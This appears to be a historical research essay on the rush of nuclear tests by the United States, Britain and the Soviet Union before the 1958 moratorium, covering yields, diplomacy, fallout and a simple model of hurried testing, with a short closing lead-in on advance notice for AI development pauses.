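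Designers had already tested two of the three warheads the previous winter. The R-12 warhead yielded between 900 and 1,200 kilotons in the autumn, more than in either winter test. The R-13 warhead had yielded 1,500 kilotons in a single test in February, and it gave almost exactly the same yield in two October tests. The four successful tests below 20 kilotons may have been trials of fission first stages, like many other small Soviet tests. The Russian catalogue classes three of the 19 tests as physics studies and the rest as weapon development.

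Crews fired twice on four days, and on 2 October the two explosions were an hour apart. When two shots were less than 48 hours apart, the crews moved the second to the Kara Sea coast, on the other side of the islands from the usual target area. All the bombs exploded in the air, and the known heights range from 270 to 2,500 metres.

The two failures, on 19 and 25 October, released less than a ton and less than 100 tons of energy respectively. It is unsafe to compare this record with the seemingly much worse one of the Nevada laboratories that month, because only the American yield predictions have been published. Without the Soviet predictions, some of the smaller Soviet yields may be unrecognised disappointments. Sakharov, who had tried to prevent the series, nevertheless called it "a great success and important from a technical point of view".

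The series also spread far more fallout than the American shots of that autumn. Megaton air bursts send much of their debris into the upper atmosphere, where winds carry it around the hemisphere. During the Soviet tests of 1961, The Press (1961), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that American experts said fallout over the United States might reach the record level set by the Russian tests of 1958. The newspaper counted seven Soviet megaton shots in 1958, which agrees with the Russian figures if one of them was the shot of 27 February.

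### An answer to Western tests

Khrushchev explained the tests to Mao, *Pravda* and Yasui by saying that the West had gone on testing. He knew fairly precisely how much testing the Americans were doing. Soviet officials announced that they had detected 32 American shots in the Pacific between 28 April and 26 July, more than Washington had made public. The true number was 31. The Federation of American Scientists reported that some in the Pentagon and the AEC suspected espionage, but that most observers thought Soviet submarines had been watching from inside the test area.

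Western testing explains why Khrushchev felt free to resume, and it made resuming much easier to defend. It does not explain the date, because he waited five months after the West had met his condition. Soviet designers also could not have built the autumn devices in response to that summer's American tests, since most of the large autumn shots tested warheads that were already well advanced the previous winter. Khalturin and colleagues agree that each side's successes drove the other's programme, but this rivalry played out over years. They find that Soviet designers usually took less than four years to repeat an American first.

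Dulles passed on a different version of the catching-up theory at a press conference. According to Time, some Western experts believed that the long talks between scientists at Geneva that summer had "opened the eyes of the Soviet Union" to how far behind it was. The talks may have affected the Soviet scientists in this way. But almost three weeks before the Geneva conference ended, Khrushchev had told Mao that he was free to test, so the talks cannot have first turned him against the halt.

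### A race against 31 October

The timing seems to support Cumming's guess that Khrushchev meant to test before the talks. The Soviet Union fired more shots in those 26 days than in all of 1957, and the series ended six days before the talks opened. Moscow had not promised to stop on 31 October, but a megaton explosion on the first day of a conference about ending tests would still have been embarrassing.

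Moscow had also set itself a kind of deadline by proposing to agree on a permanent ban within two or three weeks. If Soviet leaders believed in this timetable, all testing might be over by about 21 November, and any warhead that had not been tested successfully by then never would be. In that case, a sincere desire for a ban would have given them more reason to hurry their tests.

The pattern of the shots fits a race less well. In Nevada the pace rose steeply towards the end, and designers retested failed weapons within days. At Novaya Zemlya crews fired nine shots in the first 13 days and ten in the last 13. They fired nothing in the six days that remained after the failure of 25 October, although bad weather or a lack of further devices could explain that. Crews at the same islands also fired nine shots in 13 days in September 1961, when the Soviet Union had just resumed testing and no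 stop was in sight.

The timing is also evidence that the Soviet series was not prepared in response to Eisenhower's announcement of 22 August. The first shots came only 39 days later, and by the 22nd day Khrushchev could already tell Yasui roughly when and where they would take place. Even if he exaggerated when he said that a series took a year to prepare, most of the work must have been done before the announcement. Some shots could still have been added late. The Americans fired their first Nevada shot three weeks after the announcement, and Soviet designers could have been just as quick if they had a finished device ready.

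### A programme that was ready anyway

Sakharov's second proposal is the best evidence that the devices did not depend on the announcement. He wanted to redesign "the devices scheduled for testing", so a schedule already existed when he wrote his proposals. It included weapons that the armed forces could not adopt without a test explosion. The return of the R-12 and R-13 warheads also supports this conclusion, since six months was a reasonable time to study the winter results and build improved versions.

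Autumn was the normal testing season at Novaya Zemlya as well, and the Soviet Navy held its manoeuvres there at that time every year. Khalturin and colleagues also mention that the test site received its own icebreaker in March 1958, the month Moscow announced its halt, to keep it connected with the mainland all year. The icebreaker is weak evidence that the Soviets planned more tests, since the garrison needed supplies even without them, but the site does not seem to have been closing. The Times of India concluded in October that the halt had simply filled the usual six months between two series.

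Khrushchev still had to decide whether to fire a prepared series, and Kurchatov's journey shows that at least two of the most senior scientists thought he could decide against it. Most likely, the designers had most of the series ready for the autumn, the Western tests gave Khrushchev a reason to let them go ahead, and the approaching Geneva talks discouraged him from waiting. He would probably have tested that autumn even if Eisenhower had named no date, but it is much harder to say whether he would have fired as many as 19 shots.

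To answer that, historians would need the Soviet list of planned shots from before 22 August, to compare with the shots the crews fired. They would also need the date the leadership approved the series, and some record of whether officials chose 25 October as the last day because of the talks. The conversation with Yasui shows only that the decision was firm by 13 September. Soviet leaders also kept some of their plans private. In a cable of 28 October published by the Wilson Center (1958), the Chinese embassy in Moscow reported that Gromyko had explained the Soviet strategy for the Geneva talks to the Chinese ambassador, including a "card" that the Soviet side had agreed on internally but would not make public for the time being. The talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union tested again on 1 November, this time far from Novaya Zemlya.

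## The Soviet tests of 1 and 3 November and the exchange of accusations

The Soviet Union conducted its last two nuclear tests of 1958 on 1 and 3 November, after the American and British suspension had begun and while delegates from all three countries were meeting in Geneva. A few days earlier, Moscow had claimed the right to dozens more tests, and Washington had warned that it would plan to resume its own if the Soviet Union continued testing. Neither government carried out its threat, and the halt began without an agreement.

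### Threats on both sides

Dulles gave the American warning at a press conference on 28 October, where he was gloomy about the talks. Time reported that he passed on the theory that the Russians had discovered that summer how far behind they were and had therefore "lost interest in the suspension". McCone told the other AEC commissioners about the warning the same day. They decided to leave any position on testing after 31 October out of their announcement of the last Nevada shot.

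At 5:50 that evening Dulles met Thomas Murray, a former AEC commissioner who was going to Geneva, at the Waldorf hotel in New York. According to State Department notes of the meeting, he told Murray that the Soviets appeared to be reexamining their position, which was much less definite than what he had told reporters. He also said that the Americans should not appear divided in such delicate negotiations.

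Dulles had some reason to think that Moscow was changing its terms. Earlier in October Gromyko had said that Soviet security required as many tests as the West had carried out "over the whole period of tests". According to the Federation of American Scientists, Gromyko's deputy, Valerian Zorin, then told the United Nations that this would take at least 100 more explosions.

The Soviet government published its answer on the evening of 30 October. In *Letter Dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative*, Sobolev (1958), the Soviet representative at the United Nations, asked the Secretary-General to circulate the answer with a Soviet note to Washington. The United Nations issued both on 3 November, the day of the last Soviet test.

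In the statement Moscow called a one-year suspension "utterly unacceptable", arguing that a year was just the time the Western countries needed to analyse their last tests and prepare the next ones. American plans support this argument for the Pacific, where nobody expected another series until the spring of 1960. A one-year stop would not have prevented any Pacific tests, but it would have prevented Trumpet, the series planned for Nevada in the spring of 1959. The argument also applied to the Soviet designers, who had just finished a large series and had their own results to analyse.

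Moscow's other objection, which was harder to answer, was to Eisenhower's condition that each further year of the halt depend partly on progress towards disarmament. The Soviet government pointed out that countries had discussed disarmament for thirteen years without achieving any, and concluded that the West wanted "a free hand" to resume testing whenever it chose. A few days later the Bulgarian delegate at the United Nations asked who would judge whether there had been enough progress, if not the United States and Britain themselves. The West replied that without working inspection, nobody could check whether countries were obeying a permanent ban.

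The Soviet government also denied that it had lost interest in a ban. It said that the scientists at Geneva had never discussed how advanced each country's weapons were. It promised to stop "forthwith" once it had signed a permanent ban with the United States and Britain, even though it had carried out fewer tests than they had. It warned the Western governments that, until then, they could not decide when the Soviet Union tested.

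Washington replied the same night. The United States would keep to its one-year ban from Friday unless the Russians carried out another test, according to an Associated Press report in The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Government Will Not Stop Testing Nuclear Weapons Today* (1958). Time reported more exactly that the Russians had to keep negotiating towards a workable inspection system and set off no explosion that Western monitoring stations could detect.

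### The claim to match Western tests one for one

In its most specific threat, Moscow claimed a "full right" to go on testing until its explosions since the resumption on 30 September matched in number all the American and British explosions since 31 March. It said it would do so for as long as the two governments obstructed a permanent ban.

The Soviet government said that the United States alone had set off "some fifty" bombs since 31 March. The true number was 75: 35 in the Pacific, 3 in the South Atlantic and 37 in Nevada. Britain had added five. The Soviet Union had fired 19 by then, so it was claiming the right to 61 more tests on the true figures, or about 36 on its own count of American tests.

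The Soviet count left out about a third of the American tests. The error is odd, because in the same statement Moscow insisted that for a long time no nuclear explosion anywhere had escaped detection by other countries. Soviet officials had counted the Pacific shots almost perfectly in July. If they counted the rest of that series as accurately, their total of "some fifty" included only about 14 of the 40 shots the Americans fired afterwards. Most of the missing shots were probably Nevada tests too small to detect at such a distance, since 29 of the 37 fired there released only about a kiloton in total. The three Argus shots were secret. The Soviet drafters may also have relied on AEC announcements.

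The Soviets were right that the West had tested far more often. Their starting date made the gap look larger because it left out the 13 Soviet tests of the previous winter, but even with those, the Soviet total for 1958 was 34, less than half the Western total of 80.

The comparison looks different if it is based on yield.

| Country | Shots, 31 March to 3 November | Yield (megatons) | Shots in the notice period | Yield (megatons) |
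|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75 | 36 | 40 | 0.05 |
| Britain | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Soviet Union | 21 | 13 | 19 | 13 |

Over the period that Moscow chose, the West led by nearly four to one in shots and about three to one in yield. In the ten weeks before the stopping date, the United States fired the most shots but released the least energy. The Soviet Union fired half as many shots as the United States and released more than 250 times as much energy. Moscow accused the West of testing "on an ever-increasing scale", which was true of the number of shots that autumn but not of their yield.

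Yield is a better guide to fallout than the number of shots. When a congressional committee held hearings on fallout in 1959, the AEC supplied tables of yields, which it released to the press with its *Note to Editors and Correspondents*. The number of shots is a better guide to how many designs a laboratory could try, though not a very good one. Many of the Nevada shots were safety tests or repeats of failures, while the large Soviet shots tested warheads for important missiles. Matching the West shot for shot would not have given the Soviet Union equal knowledge, and Soviet designers can hardly have thought that it would.

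The Soviet Union also kept reducing its claim. In mid-October Zorin wanted at least 100 more explosions, which was more than the West had fired since March and makes sense only if he was counting from the beginning of the nuclear age. By 30 October Moscow was counting from 31 March. It then fired two more shots and stopped, 59 short of the Western total. It probably never planned to reach parity. The claim justified whatever tests the Soviet Union still wanted to carry out and put pressure on the West to sign.

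### Two explosions near Kapustin Yar

The Soviet Union fired the two November shots at its Kapustin Yar missile range, south of Volgograd and about 2,800 kilometres from Novaya Zemlya. The Russian catalogue that NRDC reproduces lists both as ten-kiloton explosions in the air and classes them as effects tests. They were the third and fourth Soviet launches of a missile with a live nuclear warhead, after those in February 1956 and January 1957.

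The catalogue does not name the missile or give the height of the explosions. Later lists name the R-5M, which had a range of about 750 miles, and put the explosions about 12 kilometres up. The R-5M is a slightly awkward fit because missiles from Kapustin Yar usually flew southeast towards the desert near the Aral Sea, but American instruments placed the second explosion only about 115 miles northeast of the launch site. The crews were clearly not testing the missile's range, and may have wanted to learn what a high-altitude nuclear explosion would do to aircraft or missiles, as the Americans had with Yucca in April.

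No Soviet document explains the timing. The shots had a different purpose from the autumn series and took place at a different range, so they may have followed their own schedule. But Moscow could have postponed them. It let a less important test go ahead the day after the talks opened, while Starbird had cancelled an important Polaris test rather than fire it a few hours before they began. The Soviet government had just told the West that it would choose its own dates, and the officials who approved that statement probably knew that a shot was coming.

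American instruments picked up both explosions. In its bulletin of 4 November, the CIA reported that three acoustic stations had recorded the second one at about 9.29 a.m. Greenwich time on the 3rd. The Americans also had five weak electromagnetic signals from the first. Each shot was ten kilotons, the smallest size at which the Air Force expected to identify nearly all explosions.

Sound waves could show that there had been an explosion, but only radioactive debris could prove that it was nuclear. American aircraft could not collect the debris until the wind carried it within reach, which had taken five days after the first Soviet test in August 1949. The CIA did not expect nuclear confirmation of the second November shot before the 9th. For a few days officials said publicly that they had no conclusive evidence, although they privately thought that they did. By 7 November the AEC had announced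 that the Soviet Union was still testing.

### The vote of 4 November

Meanwhile, the General Assembly voted on two rival resolutions. The United Nations' *779th Plenary Meeting* (1958) records the debate on 4 November, the day after the second test.

The first proposal, from the United States and 16 other countries, urged the countries negotiating in Geneva to reach early agreement on suspending tests under effective international control, and not to test during the talks. The Assembly adopted it by 49 votes to 9, with 22 abstentions. All nine votes against came from the Soviet Union and its allies. The proposal became part of resolution 1252, which the United Nations' *Question of disarmament* (1959) lists in four parts.

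India and 13 other countries, mostly Asian and African, proposed the second. They wanted testing to stop at once and not to restart until the countries concerned had agreed on controls. The Soviet Union voted for it, and the United States and Britain voted against it. It failed by 41 votes to 27, with 13 abstentions.

Under either text, nobody would have tested the next day, but the American one would have let the three countries test again if the talks failed. The Indian text would not, and Noble, the British minister, objected that this amounted to a permanent ban whether or not anyone ever agreed on inspection. The votes therefore had little to do with what each country was doing at the time. The Soviet Union had tested a weapon the day before it voted for an immediate stop, while the United States, which voted against one, had stopped testing four days earlier.

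Henry Cabot Lodge, the American delegate, reminded the Assembly that his country had suspended its tests the previous Friday and appealed to the Soviet Union to join it. He did not accuse Moscow of testing since then, which fits the public line of that week. He warned that a ban without controls would be a "mere paper prohibition". Zorin called the American text another of the United Nations' "paper resolutions" and predicted that it would have no practical effect. The Soviet government did what the resolution asked from that day on, but never gave the resolution as its reason.

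### Eisenhower's statement of 7 November

After the AEC's announcement, Eisenhower (1958) said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet tests relieved the United States "from any obligation under its offer". He said the United States would still continue its suspension "for the time being", and he understood that Britain would do the same. He added that he would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not shortly give up testing as well.

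He also pointed out that the United States had stopped on 31 October without completing its series, and at least the Polaris shot had been cancelled. He complained, less accurately, that the Soviet Union was continuing to test in the face of the General Assembly's resolution. The Assembly adopted that resolution on 4 November, after both of the known shots. A committee had approved the text earlier, so Moscow knew what most countries wanted, but it had not yet defied a vote of the Assembly.

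Eisenhower's statement was milder than Dulles's warning that the United States would plan to resume testing if the Soviet Union tested after 31 October. The Soviet Union had since tested twice, but Eisenhower gave it more time. He also replaced the conditional American promise of a year without tests with a commitment to refrain only for the time being.

### Whether the shots were a violation

The November shots did not violate any agreement, although some later lists of nuclear tests describe them as coming after an agreed end to testing. The Soviet Union had not agreed to any date for stopping. It had accepted 31 October as the date for talks, but it had called a one-year suspension meaningless in August and rejected one again the night before the talks opened. Its promise of 31 March to stop testing had lapsed under its own terms when the West tested in April. The Assembly's resolution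 came too late to apply to the two shots, and it was only a recommendation, which the Soviet Union had voted against.

The Soviet government knew that the American suspension depended on the Soviet Union not testing, and it had spent months demanding that everybody stop immediately. Firing two shots in the first four days of a conference on ending tests was at best a poor way to show good faith. But the tests did not break any agreement, and the Soviet government had said openly that it might continue testing.

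Eisenhower accordingly said only that the United States no longer had to keep its promise, not that Moscow had broken one. The Soviet Union had failed to meet a condition that Washington had attached to its own promise.

### Why both sides then stopped

By 7 November each government had publicly declared itself free to test, but neither did. The simplest explanation for the first few months is that neither had much ready to fire. The American laboratories had spent ten weeks using up the devices they had ready, and Bradbury wanted to stop and take stock. At Novaya Zemlya the polar night was about to begin, and Soviet crews had just used 19 devices there, so the Soviet Union could hardly have fired 59 more shots that winter, whatever it claimed.

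By the spring of 1959 both countries could have had new devices to test, so a lack of devices cannot explain why the halt continued. From then on, politics mattered more. Whoever tested first would take the blame for ending the halt and perhaps the talks, and would free the other side to test too. Khrushchev had justified his autumn series by pointing to Western tests, and he could no longer do that. Another Soviet series would also have allowed the American laboratories, which most experts thought were ahead, to resume testing.

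Some people around Eisenhower wanted to resume testing. McCone said at his first press conference that the halt would "delay and probably prevent" the development of clean weapons, and Time reported that many policy planners were uneasy that the country had stopped without any inspection. But Eisenhower also had to consider foreign opinion. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, lists world opinion and pressure from allies among the main influences on the American position, along with the state of the Soviet programme and the fear that more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The two ten-kiloton Soviet shots did little to change any of these. If he had resumed testing because of them, he would have lost the credit for stopping, and his laboratories were not ready to carry out more tests.

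Why the Soviet Union stopped testing after 3 November is partly guesswork. No record of a decision to stop has come to light, and there may have been no such decision. Moscow never gave the renunciation Eisenhower had asked for, and he never withdrew his statement that the United States was free to test.

Time reported that Washington extended the American suspension by two months when the first year ran out. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) said the United States would be free to test from the end of December, but promised to announce any resumption first. None of the three countries tested again until the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, so the halt lasted two years and ten months.

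## Whether advance notice caused the rush, and what the rush gained and cost

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union conducted 116 nuclear tests in 1958. The United States conducted 77 of them, more than in the three previous years combined, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. Most of the 116 would probably have gone ahead without an announced stopping date, and the advance notice made a clear difference only in Nevada.

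| Series | When those in charge expected or knew of a stop | Shots planned before | Shots planned after | Shots fired | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, January to March | Soviet leaders chose the date; when the designers learned of it is unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 13 | 3.4 |
| Hardtack I | A stop in September looked possible from March | 25, plus up to 3 | About 35 | 35 | 35.6 |
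| Argus | From the start | None | 2, then 3 | 3 | Under 0.01 |
| Grapple Z | Macmillan had a date by 20 August | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Hardtack II | The laboratories had a date on 22 August | 11 to 14 | 32, then 38 | 37 | 0.05 |
| Soviet, autumn | The American date was public from 22 August | Unknown | Unknown | 19 | 12.8 |
| Soviet, November | As above | Unknown | Unknown | 2 | 0.02 |

### Expecting a ban, having a date and answering the other side

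American officials began to hurry a year before Eisenhower made his offer. In August 1957, during the disarmament talks in London, the AEC and the military liaison committee agreed to speed up testing because of the talks, according to Hewlett and Holl in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. That month Strauss told Eisenhower that he had already halved the number of shots the laboratories and the Defense Department wanted. He expected 25 shots, so they must have asked for about 50. The prospect of a ban had therefore influenced the plan for Hardtack I, and the laboratories had many more tests to propose once Strauss stopped limiting the number.

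The same expectation of a halt, before a date was set, explains the June additions in the Pacific and the haste of Argus. It had much less effect in Nevada, where Ogle found that the plan had not changed significantly by early August. The list of planned tests there then more than doubled within weeks of the announcement. The main change was that everyone now knew the date, since the laboratories, the test site and the man in charge were the same.

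Soviet tests had little visible effect on the number of American tests. When Strauss asked for more Pacific shots in June, he did not mention the Soviet series of the previous winter. The Soviet tests in October came too late to affect most of the Nevada list, and the shots that officials added that month were mostly repeats of American shots that had failed. Starbird asked the laboratories only on 28 October what they could fire if the Soviet Union kept testing, and nothing came of it.

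Khrushchev used Western testing to justify resuming Soviet tests, but it did not determine when he resumed them. The physicist Hans Bethe suggested a different link between the two programmes when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in the spring. He thought the Russians had rushed to finish their winter tests before the Americans began Hardtack, which would have let Moscow announce its halt just as the American series was about to start.

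### How many shots the announcement added

The Nevada crews fired 37 shots. Nobody can know how many of these the announcement added, because that depends on how many they would have fired without it. Sources also give three versions of the earlier plan. Ogle counts four underground weapon shots and seven safety tests, Eisenhower's approval in June covered about 13 shots, and the Defense Nuclear Agency's history lists 14.

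The highest estimate takes the smallest plan and assumes that it would not have grown at all. The announcement then added 26 shots.

The lowest estimate starts with the 23 shots beyond the planned 14 and subtracts those that might have happened anyway. The Pacific list had grown by about a third without any announced date, and similar growth in Nevada would have added about five shots. Officials also added six shots during the series, mostly to repeat failed tests, which designers might have done in any year. Subtracting both groups leaves 12. This is probably too low, because the growth in the Pacific also included some repeats.

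The announcement of 22 August added between 12 and 26 American shots, and about 20 is a reasonable guess. The estimate rests on the assumptions that Hardtack II would otherwise have ended in mid-November as planned, and that nothing else in late August would have enlarged it. The total excludes the Pacific and Argus shots because planners had settled both series before the announcement.

Even 26 shots of this size released very little energy. The announcement also ended plans for Trumpet, a series of 15 or so shots in Nevada, and Willow, a Pacific series planned for 1960. The laboratories would probably have fired some of the 12 to 26 shots in those series otherwise. Over two years, the announcement very probably prevented more American shots than it added.

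No such estimate is possible for the Soviet tests because no list of planned shots from before 22 August is public. The announcement might have added none of the 19 autumn shots or many of them. A figure near 19 is very unlikely, since the designers evidently had much of the series ready, but the evidence doesn't narrow the range further. It would be a mistake to apply the American proportion, because the Nevada crews added mostly small shots that they could hang from a balloon within weeks, while over nine-tenths of the Soviet yield came from warheads that had been in preparation for months.

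### When it pays to bring a test forward

A simple calculation shows why a date can matter so much. A laboratory can fire a test now, paying an extra cost c for hurrying, or it can wait. The result would be worth V today. If the laboratory waits, there is a chance q that its government will still allow the test, and by then the result will have kept only a share d of its value. Hurrying brings V − c, and waiting brings qdV on average. The laboratory does better by hurrying if

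V(1 − qd) > c.

The left-hand side is the laboratory's expected loss from waiting. It grows as a later test becomes less likely or as delay does more damage.

In this invented example, one test is worth 10 units and a minor one is worth 4. Hurrying a test reduces its net value by 3 units, and a result that comes six months late keeps nine-tenths of its value.

| Situation | Chance of testing later (q) | Expected loss from waiting, important test | Expected loss from waiting, minor test |
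|---|---|---|---|
| No ban in sight | 0.95 | 1.45 | 0.58 |
| A ban likely, no date | 0.7 | 3.7 | 1.48 |
| A date announced | 0.2 | 8.2 | 3.28 |

If no ban is expected, the laboratory should wait before running either test. Once a ban is likely, it should hurry the important one. Once the government announces a date, it is slightly better to hurry even the minor test than to wait.

The length of the notice also affects the cost of hurrying. If a government stopped testing overnight, q would fall just as far, but no laboratory could respond by testing sooner. A few weeks' notice allows some tests at great expense, and a few months allow more at lower cost. Each extra week therefore tends to enlarge the rush, as long as the laboratories have devices to fire.

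The calculation leaves out the ordinary cost of a test, k. If a laboratory waits and a ban then prevents the test, it saves that money, so hurrying is slightly less attractive than the formula implies. Including this saving changes the right-hand side to c + k(1 − q). For an existing device, the laboratory has already spent most of the money, so the correction is small.

Nevada fits the rule well. After 22 August the laboratories brought forward the Polaris tests they needed most, but they also fired many safety tests and small devices that nobody had thought urgent in July. Hardtack I fits too, because a ban had become likely and an extra shot cost little while the ships and crews were still at Enewetak. Argus also fits, but haste meant relying on an unreliable missile. The British had a deadline as well, but they added no tests to Grapple Z because they had already planned every test they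 needed, and American designs were about to make further ones less valuable.

The two American laboratories faced the same deadline but reacted differently. The rule can explain this only if they valued tests differently, and they did. In March, Teller gave Starbird a thick list of work and told him it was far more than Livermore could do. In January, Bradbury had told Starbird that the laboratories were making very little progress for each dollar they spent. After the halt began, Bradbury said that a delay of a few months mattered little because "it takes four years to get from test to stockpile."

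The Soviet autumn series is compatible with the rule but does not test it. If Khrushchev believed that a permanent ban was weeks away, q was close to zero for him and almost any finished device was worth firing. But he might equally have fired the devices in October because that was when they were ready.

Adams, the Polaris shot that Starbird cancelled in the early hours of 31 October, looks like an exception to the rule, since the device was ready and the test mattered. The rule fits his decision only if c includes embarrassment at Geneva. Including it is reasonable, but if c can include anything, the rule will fit any decision after the event. The rule is more useful for predicting which tests people will hurry when the politics stay the same.

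### What could be ready in ten weeks

Many tests worth hurrying could not be ready before the halt. In June three Americans about to leave for the conference of experts in Geneva told Strauss that they urgently needed an underground explosion larger than Rainier, to learn how well instruments could detect one. Livermore wanted to fire 40 kilotons. Strauss thought October might be possible, but the laboratory found that even with hurried construction the shot would not be ready until November or December. The largest underground shot fired before the halt was Blanca, at 22 kilotons. The deadline therefore ruled out a test that would have helped inspectors police a ban, though there was still time to fire small devices hung from balloons.

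The rush was also limited by which devices were ready to test. After the announcement, the Defense Department wanted a Pacific shot to test the W38, a new warhead for intercontinental missiles. Los Alamos had only just received the job. Bradbury offered on 22 August to test the warhead by 10 October, but by 26 August he was warning that the date was slipping. Eisenhower refused the shot two days later, though it might not have been ready in time anyway.

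Weather also limited testing and kept the laboratories from firing the Adams shot. Money was hardly a limit, since Starbird had told the laboratories in June not to worry about it. Longer notice would probably have produced more tests, and especially larger ones, since tunnels and new warheads took months to prepare.

### What the laboratories gained

About seven of the 19 weapon shots in Nevada gave roughly the yield their designers wanted. They included Socorro, which tested the small Los Alamos warhead; Sanford and Blanca, both for Polaris; and Logan, for a weapon to shoot down missiles. Polaris submarines went on patrol in November 1960, while the halt was still in force, and the small Los Alamos warhead armed the Davy Crockett infantry weapon from 1961. Both weapons had depended heavily on the autumn tests. Without those tests, the armed forces would have had to wait, use a different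 design or accept a warhead that its designers had not shown to be safe.

The W38 warhead's history suggests that a missing test did less harm than officials had feared. The AEC had thought its test important enough to seek an exception to the end of the Pacific series. Work on the warhead moved from Los Alamos to Livermore, and it entered service in 1961 or 1962 without a test. The armed forces retired it in 1965, and according to Ogle nobody ever fired one. The case does not show that tests were unnecessary, since Livermore could draw on earlier designs and nobody can be sure how well the W38 would have worked.

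The laboratories could not make full use of what they had learned. They worked through the Nevada results fairly quickly, but they struggled to understand how the second stages of the hydrogen bombs had behaved in the Pacific, partly because their computers were too weak. A rush produces data faster than people can study them, so the later tests benefit less from the earlier ones. Libby had made much the same complaint in June.

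The weapons community later regretted most that nobody had hurried to repeat Teak. Teak and Orange, the two large high-altitude shots, had gone off in the wrong place and in cloudy weather. Herman Hoerlin of Los Alamos asked for a repeat, but Starbird turned him down eight days before the announcement. When the United States tested at high altitude again in 1962, the results surprised everyone. Ogle, who took part in both series, thought a second Teak might have changed the course of events considerably.

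Weapons officials also complained about losing the ability to test. In a foreword to Ogle's book, John Foster, a former director of Livermore, called the return to testing "technically agonizing, operationally painful, and economically very costly". The halt caused most of this difficulty, but the rush contributed. On 22 August Starbird told his staff to drop projects meant to make later tests cheaper or to expand the test sites. By concentrating on October, the AEC gave up some of its preparation for a possible return to testing.

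### Fallout

Strontium-90 in the air, rain and milk of the northern hemisphere peaked in the spring of 1959, but levels had been rising since long before the autumn of 1958. In 1957 the AEC's advisers on biology and medicine reported that strontium-90 had increased markedly in soil since 1954 and was increasing steadily in milk. They also warned that fallout would continue for a considerable time after testing stopped.

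The 19 Soviet autumn shots released 12.8 of the year's roughly 57 megatons, or between a fifth and a quarter. That is only a rough guide to their share of the strontium, which may have been quite different. Strontium-90 comes only from fission, and the Soviet Union did not publish how much of each yield came from fission. Debris that enters the upper atmosphere in the Arctic also comes down sooner, and mostly in the north, so the autumn shots probably supplied more than a quarter of the new strontium that fell on northern countries that spring.

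In his memoirs, quoted in sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist*, Sakharov estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill 10,000 people. At that rate, the Soviet autumn series would eventually kill 128,000 people. His calculation for the carbon from a "clean" bomb gives about 85,000 deaths for the same series. The higher figure presumably also includes other kinds of fallout.

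A modern estimate of the harm from the Nevada series is much lower than Sakharov's. Nuclear Weapon Archive, using a 1997 study by the National Cancer Institute, puts the total dose to American thyroid glands at 160 person-rads, equivalent to one rad each for 160 people. It gives odds of about 20 to 1 against even one extra case of cancer. Sakharov's figure would imply about 185 deaths from the 18.5 kilotons exploded above ground.

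The modern estimate covers only the effect of radioactive iodine, which decays within weeks, on one organ in one country. Sakharov counted harm to everyone in the world over thousands of years, most of it from doses far too small to measure. Many later specialists have accepted, at least as a working rule, his assumption that small doses do proportionate harm, but nobody has been able to confirm it at such low levels. By either method, the shots that the announcement added in Nevada did very little damage compared with the Soviet series.

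How much of the harm from the autumn's fallout came from advance notice therefore depends mostly on whether the approaching talks led Khrushchev to fire more large weapons than he otherwise would have, which nobody can know. If they did not, advance notice did almost no harm to health. But even one added megaton shot would have released more than twenty times as much energy as all of Hardtack II.

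### Trust at Geneva

The tests damaged confidence before the negotiators met. In mid-October the Federation of American Scientists reported in its newsletter that the tests had dampened hopes that nuclear testing might end on 31 October. The State Department took the new Soviet series as proof that the March halt had been propaganda. The Federation also quoted a Washington Post editorial arguing that the main purpose of a suspension was to build confidence, since it would not by itself disarm anyone.

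American officials still distrusted the Soviet Union as the halt approached. On 21 October General Alvin Luedecke, who commanded the Pacific task force and would soon be the AEC's general manager, wrote that the Soviet Union would resume testing when it suited it, regardless of any agreement. Ten days later Starbird warned that Moscow would probably drag out the talks and cooperate just enough to keep the Americans from testing.

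Both men had distrusted the Soviet Union before October, so the rush probably confirmed their opinions more than it formed them. The talks still opened on time. The clearest practical effect of the rush was that Washington planned for a breakdown from the first day, and the AEC ordered its laboratories to stay ready to test.

### Whether the rush bought consent

The rush may have been necessary for the halt. On this view, the AEC, the Defense Department and the laboratories accepted a suspension because they could finish their most important tests first, but they would have fought a sudden stop, and Eisenhower might have lost.

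This argument has some merit. Every serious American proposal of 1958 let Hardtack I finish. On 24 March Eisenhower and his advisers met to prepare for the Soviet halt, which they knew was coming. Dulles suggested preempting it by promising to stop testing for two years once Hardtack was over. Eisenhower's scientific advisers, who favored a ban, did not challenge the series either. Britain also got to finish its series.

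The testers' mood also supports the argument. Ogle remembers that most of them welcomed the halt, because they had plenty of data to analyze and the whole organization was "tired, tired, tired". A laboratory that has just fired every device it had ready loses less from a halt than one with finished devices still untested.

But all of this concerns tests that were already planned. The order of events suggests that the AEC's consent did not depend on the extra 12 to 26 tests in Nevada, because Eisenhower had decided on the halt before Starbird telephoned the laboratories to ask what they could fire. No known document shows that McCone or the Defense Department demanded a longer Nevada list in return for their agreement.

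Eisenhower does not seem to have needed their agreement either. In August 1957 Strauss warned him that a long suspension would drive the best scientists out of the laboratories, and Eisenhower replied that the world situation made the point irrelevant. According to Hewlett and Holl, Dulles brought together his own disarmament advisers in April 1958 and so set a new course without formal approval from the AEC or the Defense Department. Both were still objecting that summer, and Eisenhower overruled them.

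The objectors won concessions, mostly about what would happen after 31 October. The offer left room for peaceful nuclear explosions, and the Federation of American Scientists reported that the Pentagon and the AEC were said to have given their support in return for this. On the day of the announcement, Eisenhower wrote to the laboratory directors that weapons development must continue with "no less urgency than in the past". McCone told them that they must be able to resume testing as quickly as possible.

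The extra tests do not seem to have made the laboratories that fired them more willing to accept the halt. Los Alamos accepted it readily, but its director, Bradbury, had been open to one since January. Livermore had fired its full share of the Nevada shots, yet its staff kept looking for ways to test underground, in deep space or under the name of peaceful explosions. Ogle writes that they were "fighting desperately" for future tests.

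## Advance notice in proposals to pause AI development

In 1958, the weapons laboratories hurried when they thought a ban was likely, and much more once they had a date. AI developers might do the same before a pause, but there is no direct evidence because no government has yet given them a date to stop. The closest evidence comes from narrower rules about AI and from a study of landowners in North Carolina.

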